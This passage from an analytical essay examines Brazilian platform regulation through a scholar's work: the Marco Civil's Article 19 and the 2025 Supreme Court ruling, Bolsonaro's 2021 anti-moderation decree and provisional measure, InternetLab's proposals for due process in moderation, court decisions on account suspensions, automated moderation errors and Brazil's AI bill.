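The chapter reported that many people expected the court to strike down Article 19 or greatly reduce its protection, and that the pending case put pressure on Congress to legislate first. The same passage appears in a draft of *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* from January 2024, almost a year and a half before the ruling. The court did reduce the protection, and Congress did not act in time. Monteiro does not seem to have published a comment on the ruling.

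His broader thesis holds up well. The ruling leaves the Electoral Court's rules in place and sends online marketplaces to consumer law. It requires platforms operating in Brazil to have a representative there, as Moraes had demanded of X a year earlier. Its duty of care resembles the one in the April 2023 draft, but it omits public health and applies at all times, not only in a crisis. *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in WILMap, a Stanford database of internet liability laws, notes that the statute's wording has not changed.

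The dispute over a regulator has also moved away from Congress. In its 2026 text, the court accepted that the executive may regulate and supervise the platforms' new obligations within constitutional limits. Baker McKenzie says this may support two federal decrees issued on the subject that year. If that reading is right, the government has gained much of the power that contributed to the fake news bill's failure.

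The chapter's title is nevertheless an overstatement, because Article 19 still governs defamation and private messages. The argument for that rule is strongest for defamation, where a company is often least able to tell who is right.

### Defenders and critics of the courts

The best defence of the courts starts with the attack of 8 January 2023, when Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Human Rights Watch's *A Tipping Point for Free Speech and Judicial Independence in Brazil* (2025) says the Supreme Court stepped in after platforms and Congress had failed to stem online disinformation. Görgen, on the Lawfare podcast, called the Article 19 ruling a good temporary solution before the 2026 elections.

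Monteiro has also criticised the platforms. In a comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, he wrote that Meta had said very little about its actions before the attack in Brasília. After the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, by contrast, the company changed its policies and its top executives spoke publicly. The board later overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which a Brazilian general urged people to go to Congress and the Supreme Court.

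Free-speech critics object to how much power one judge holds. Jeff Kosseff and Jacob Mchangama made this argument after Moraes barred Bolsonaro from giving interviews that could be shared on social media, according to The Future of Free Speech, which Mchangama directs. On the Lawfare podcast, law professor Joan Barata described the Article 19 ruling as a compromise that probably pleases nobody. He also said people who questioned the fake news bill risked looking like defenders of Bolsonaro or the technology companies, which made honest criticism harder.

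An emergency can justify quick orders in the last days of an election, but it is a weaker reason for silencing a campaign against a bill six months later or withholding enforcement figures a year later. The survival of Brazilian democracy also does not prove that the orders saved it. Washington Brazil Office's *Alexandre de Moraes and Shaken Democracy in Brazil* argues that it is impossible to isolate Moraes's share of the credit, and that his approach also did the court some harm.

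Unsealing the files of the Supreme Court's inquiry into fake news would help settle part of this dispute. According to DefesaNet's *The judge who would rule the internet*, Moraes has suspended hundreds of accounts, most of them supportive of Bolsonaro, but nobody outside the inquiry knows the total. The imbalance could reflect bias, or it could mean that Bolsonaro's supporters broke the law more often. To tell which, researchers would need to see the posts, the reasons for each order, and the cases in which Moraes decided not to act.

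## Policy advice on content moderation and AI

In 2021 the federal Ministry of Tourism drafted a presidential decree that would have barred online services from restricting posts or accounts without a court order, apart from a list of exceptions. The Electoral Court and the justice ministry would later demand the opposite, that platforms remove posts. The draft became public in May 2021, and Monteiro and his InternetLab co-authors responded to it that August in their report on content moderation.

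The government based its argument on Article 19 of the Marco Civil. It read the article's court-order requirement as limiting removal as well as liability, so that a service could remove a post only if a court ordered it to. Monteiro and colleagues reply that the article dealt only with liability for leaving a post up.

The government also cited Article 8, which voids contract terms that violate free expression, and presented the decree as filling in the details. But a president may use a decree only to carry out a law that Congress has passed. Deciding what every website in the country may delete involves too many hard choices to count as detail. The authors wanted Congress and the public to help make those choices.

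### The case against a ban on moderation

Spam is the simplest example of what is wrong with such a ban. More than 80% of the channels YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2021 had broken its rules on spam, scams or misleading content. Facebook removed almost a billion pieces of spam in the same period. Much spam is lawful. An advertisement for homemade cakes harms nobody, but a social network that shows little else is useless. Companies also need some discretion in defining spam, because spammers look for gaps in any fixed list.

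The draft would also have affected sites with a narrow purpose. The Marco Civil puts the recipe site TudoGostoso in the same legal category as Facebook, so the site would have needed a court order to delete a poem. The draft would have affected Wikipedia too, which depends on volunteers who undo one another's edits and occasionally ban vandals.

The draft's exceptions were also a problem because they let platforms remove nudity, depictions of drug use and lessons on breaking into computer systems, some of which is lawful in Brazil. If removing lawful speech is censorship, as the government maintained, it is hard to see why a nude painting deserves less protection than other lawful posts. The authors add that the American Convention on Human Rights, which is part of Brazilian law, allows restrictions on speech only when a law sets them out.

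These exceptions were also vague, and the executive would have enforced them. It could have punished a platform for wrongly removing a post or wrongly keeping one, with penalties up to a ban on operating in Brazil. A company in doubt would therefore have tried to guess what officials wanted. For example, it might have left up a government supporter's incitement to violence but deleted pictures of a protest as praise for a criminal organisation.

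The draft's copyright argument was even weaker. It assumed that users hold copyright in everything they post and that platforms must therefore keep it online. But a tweet wishing someone a happy birthday isn't original enough for copyright. Where copyright exists, the user's licence allows the platform to show the work but doesn't require it to.

Better drafting could have answered some of these objections. The government could have exempted spam and limited the ban to the largest social networks, which would have spared recipe sites and Wikipedia. But the danger of government capture would have remained as long as officials under the president decided which removals were legal.

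### Bolsonaro's provisional measure

Instead of issuing the decree, Bolsonaro adopted provisional measure 1068 on 6 September 2021, the eve of Independence Day. A provisional measure has the force of a statute as soon as the president issues it, but lapses if Congress doesn't act on it within 60 days, with one possible extension. The measure avoided the objection that a decree can't change the law, but it still bypassed public consultation.

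The measure allowed social media platforms to moderate only listed types of content, and misinformation was not on the list. In *The Last Breaths of Brazil’s Marco Civil?*, Monteiro recalls writing in the online magazine *Rest of World* that the measure's vague categories would push platforms to stay "on the government's good side".

The measure lasted about a week. The Supreme Court suspended it on the same night that Congress rejected it without a vote. Bolsonaro then sent Congress a bill with the same wording, which made little progress. His defeat did not settle what the Marco Civil means. According to Monteiro's chapter, some courts have held that the law forbids platforms to remove lawful speech.

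### Regulating how platforms decide

The InternetLab authors also oppose leaving the companies unregulated. They compare the biggest social networks to governments of almost public spaces, and argue that users need rights against these networks. Under their procedural approach, each platform would write its own rules, and the law would regulate how it applies them. They base the approach on the Santa Clara Principles and a report by Al Sur, a coalition of Latin American digital rights groups.

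A platform that restricted a post would have to tell the user which post it was, which rule it broke and how to appeal. It would also have to say how it found the post, for example through software, a complaint from another user or a government order. Someone who had no part in the original decision would hear the appeal. The user could supply more information and would get a written answer with reasons.

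Platforms would also publish their rules in Portuguese, explain when they use software or human reviewers, and disclose how many moderators they assign to Brazil. They would regularly report how many posts and accounts they removed after users or systems flagged them, broken down by format, place and source of the complaint. In 2021 companies generally published worldwide totals, from which Brazilians could learn little about their own country.

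The authors accept that these duties have drawbacks. Spammers can exploit detailed information about how a platform detects them. Expensive requirements may also strengthen the largest companies, since smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Rights designed for Facebook users make little sense on Wikipedia, where contributors are more like co-authors.

Supervision is the least developed part of the plan. The authors insist on an independent supervisor but warn against copying the national regulators in the European Union's proposed Digital Services Act. They were worried because Brazil had planned an independent data protection authority and then placed it under the president's office. They suggest first trying codes of conduct, or stronger forums that bring together government, companies and civil society. This caution was understandable under Bolsonaro, but a code of conduct may carry no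 penalty, which would leave users to rely on the companies' goodwill or go to court.

Similar ideas later appeared in the fake news bill's rules on notice and appeal. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling also requires platforms to adopt their own rules on due process and publish yearly transparency reports.

After the attack on Brasília, Monteiro returned to transparency in a March 2023 comment to the Oversight Board, complaining that the public still couldn't tell what Meta's policy had been or when it had applied. He contrasted this with Meta's public response to the Washington attack, but the contrast is better evidence of secrecy than of inaction, because a company can act without announcing it. The Board corrected one mistake when it decided against leaving up the general's video, but its decision couldn't replace a full account from Meta of what the company had done before the Brasília attack.

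### The breast-cancer post

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted an image to support Pink October, a breast-cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed nipples. An automated system removed the post under Instagram's nudity rules, although they expressly allowed nipples in posts raising awareness of the disease. Facebook, which owned Instagram, admitted the error before the Oversight Board ruled on the case, but it restored the post only in early December, after the campaign month had ended. In a comment to the Board, Monteiro and others at InternetLab warned that restoring a post may not undo the harm.

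Brazilian law hasn't settled what the user could have demanded. Constitutional rights in Brazil generally apply between private parties as well as against the state, and it would be unusual to claim that a platform's free speech outweighs that of its users. *The Last Breaths of Brazil’s Marco Civil?* describes three views of what follows from this, and Monteiro doesn't choose between them there.

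On one view, users have the same rights against a platform as against the state. The state could not ban photographs that help people recognise cancer, so Instagram could not remove them either, whatever its rules. Instagram would probably also have to drop its general ban on nudity, since much nudity is lawful. Monteiro says this view was arguably behind Bolsonaro's measure. Yet the government's May draft let platforms remove nudity, so it would not have protected the cancer-awareness post.

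Another view gives users a right to fair treatment under rules that the platform writes. Instagram could ban nudity, but it would have to explain each removal and hear the user's side, and a judge could review its reasons. Of the three views, this is the closest to the 2021 report. The user would win easily, because Instagram had broken its own rule, but the decision might come too late to help an October campaign, because the report's list of requirements for appeals contains no deadline.

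On the remaining view, courts could also limit the rules themselves. If Instagram had made no exception for breast cancer, the removal would have followed its rules, and fair procedure might have given the user only a clear explanation. A court with power over the rules could have required an exception for medical images. But judges would then be deciding what platforms may prohibit, which the procedural approach is meant to keep out of the law.

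### How judges handle users' claims

Brazilian judges often decide content moderation disputes by asking whether the platform justified its action. Silva, Dutra and Santarém (2025), in *Court decisions on due process in social media content moderation*, examined 191 decisions from five state courts, dated from September 2022 to August 2024. They wrote the study for IRIS, a Brazilian research centre on the internet and society, with support from Google.

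Judges ruled in favour of restoring the account or content in 84.8% of cases. In about 84% of decisions, they found that the platform had not adequately justified its action, either to the user or in court. One judge criticised a company for giving a "laconic explanation" that an account had broken community standards, without saying what its owner had done. These results fit the fair-treatment view best, although only 7.9% of decisions expressly mentioned due process in moderation.

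In 28.3% of cases, the judge cited no legal provision when deciding the dispute over moderation. Other judges relied on the Marco Civil, consumer law or the constitution. This supports Monteiro's observation that users often win such cases even though the courts haven't developed a theory of their free speech rights against platforms.

The study is much less informative about a case like the breast-cancer post. Of its 191 cases, 181 concerned suspended accounts and only four concerned removed content. About 80% of the suspended accounts belonged to people or organisations that used them for work, which gave them a financial reason to sue that someone who loses a single post seldom has.

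The success rate also doesn't show how often platforms make mistakes, because most users never sue. Two-thirds of the decisions came from São Paulo, even though the researchers used fewer search terms there to limit the state's share of the sample. A ruling for the user did not always mean that the account had followed the rules. Silva and colleagues suggest that judges might have upheld some suspensions if the companies had explained them properly.

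### Automated moderation and AI law

The breast-cancer post was one of several examples Monteiro and colleagues used to criticise automated moderation. They argued that the software large platforms need to handle so many posts could miss the difference between a parody and an illegal copy, or between a protest and a call to violence. They cited an InternetLab study of Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. Perspective rated a significant number of drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use mock insults among themselves, and the software could not distinguish these from real abuse.

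This was a fair criticism of the tools of 2021. Large language models have since become much better at recognising irony and context, and a platform could use one to check a removal against the exceptions in its rules. In 2025, Silva and colleagues still called errors affecting vulnerable groups a recurring problem, but the research they cited for this dated from 2021 to 2023. The case for giving reasons is less dated than the examples, because users need to know which rule they broke even when the system is accurate.

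Monteiro does not appear to have published a position on Brazil's AI bill. He moderated a discussion of an early draft with Justice Ricardo Cueva of the Superior Court of Justice and the legal scholar Laura Schertel Mendes, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Governance Series*.

Brazil's Bill No. 2338 of 2023 would set general rules for developing and using AI. The Senate-approved version bans some uses, such as analysing people's personalities to predict whether they will commit crimes. It has a separate category for high-risk systems and creates a national supervision system, according to Campos Thomaz's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The bill then went to a special committee of the lower house. In November 2025 a public database of AI laws still listed Pacheco's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* as a proposal. President Lula has sent Congress a separate bill on AI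 governance, according to MLex's *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*.

Monteiro's teaching gives a better idea of his work on AI. In spring 2024 he taught "The Global Law and Policy of Artificial Intelligence" at Yale, a course open to law students and graduate students of global affairs. A year later he taught a broader course on computing and politics with the computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum. Its syllabus, Feigenbaum and Monteiro's *CPSC 310* (2025), assigns him three lectures on AI governance, which cover what AI governance is, how transparent and understandable AI systems are, and the roles of ethics, trust and risk management.

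The readings include Luke Munn's "The Uselessness of AI Ethics" and an article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford on the limits of using transparency to hold algorithms accountable. Teachers often assign work they disagree with, so the list doesn't reveal Monteiro's views.

### Would appeals and transparency change outcomes?

The limits of transparency that Ananny and Crawford discuss also apply to the 2021 InternetLab report. Its rules are practical enough for a legislator to copy into a statute or a company to adopt on its own. But a platform could follow them all, send every user a precise explanation, and still reject nearly every appeal. The report describes appeals as a practice still at an early stage and offers no evidence on how many wrongful removals better appeals would reverse.

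The court decisions can't fill that gap. Better explanations might help users show that a platform made a mistake, or they might mainly help platforms defend their decisions in court. Either would improve on unexplained suspensions, but only the first would restore more wrongly removed posts.

A platform could test this by sending full reasons to a random half of the users whose posts it removes and its usual notice to the rest. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group appeal, how many succeed and how many days they wait. The report already recommends giving independent researchers access to platforms' data, and they would need that access to check the results.
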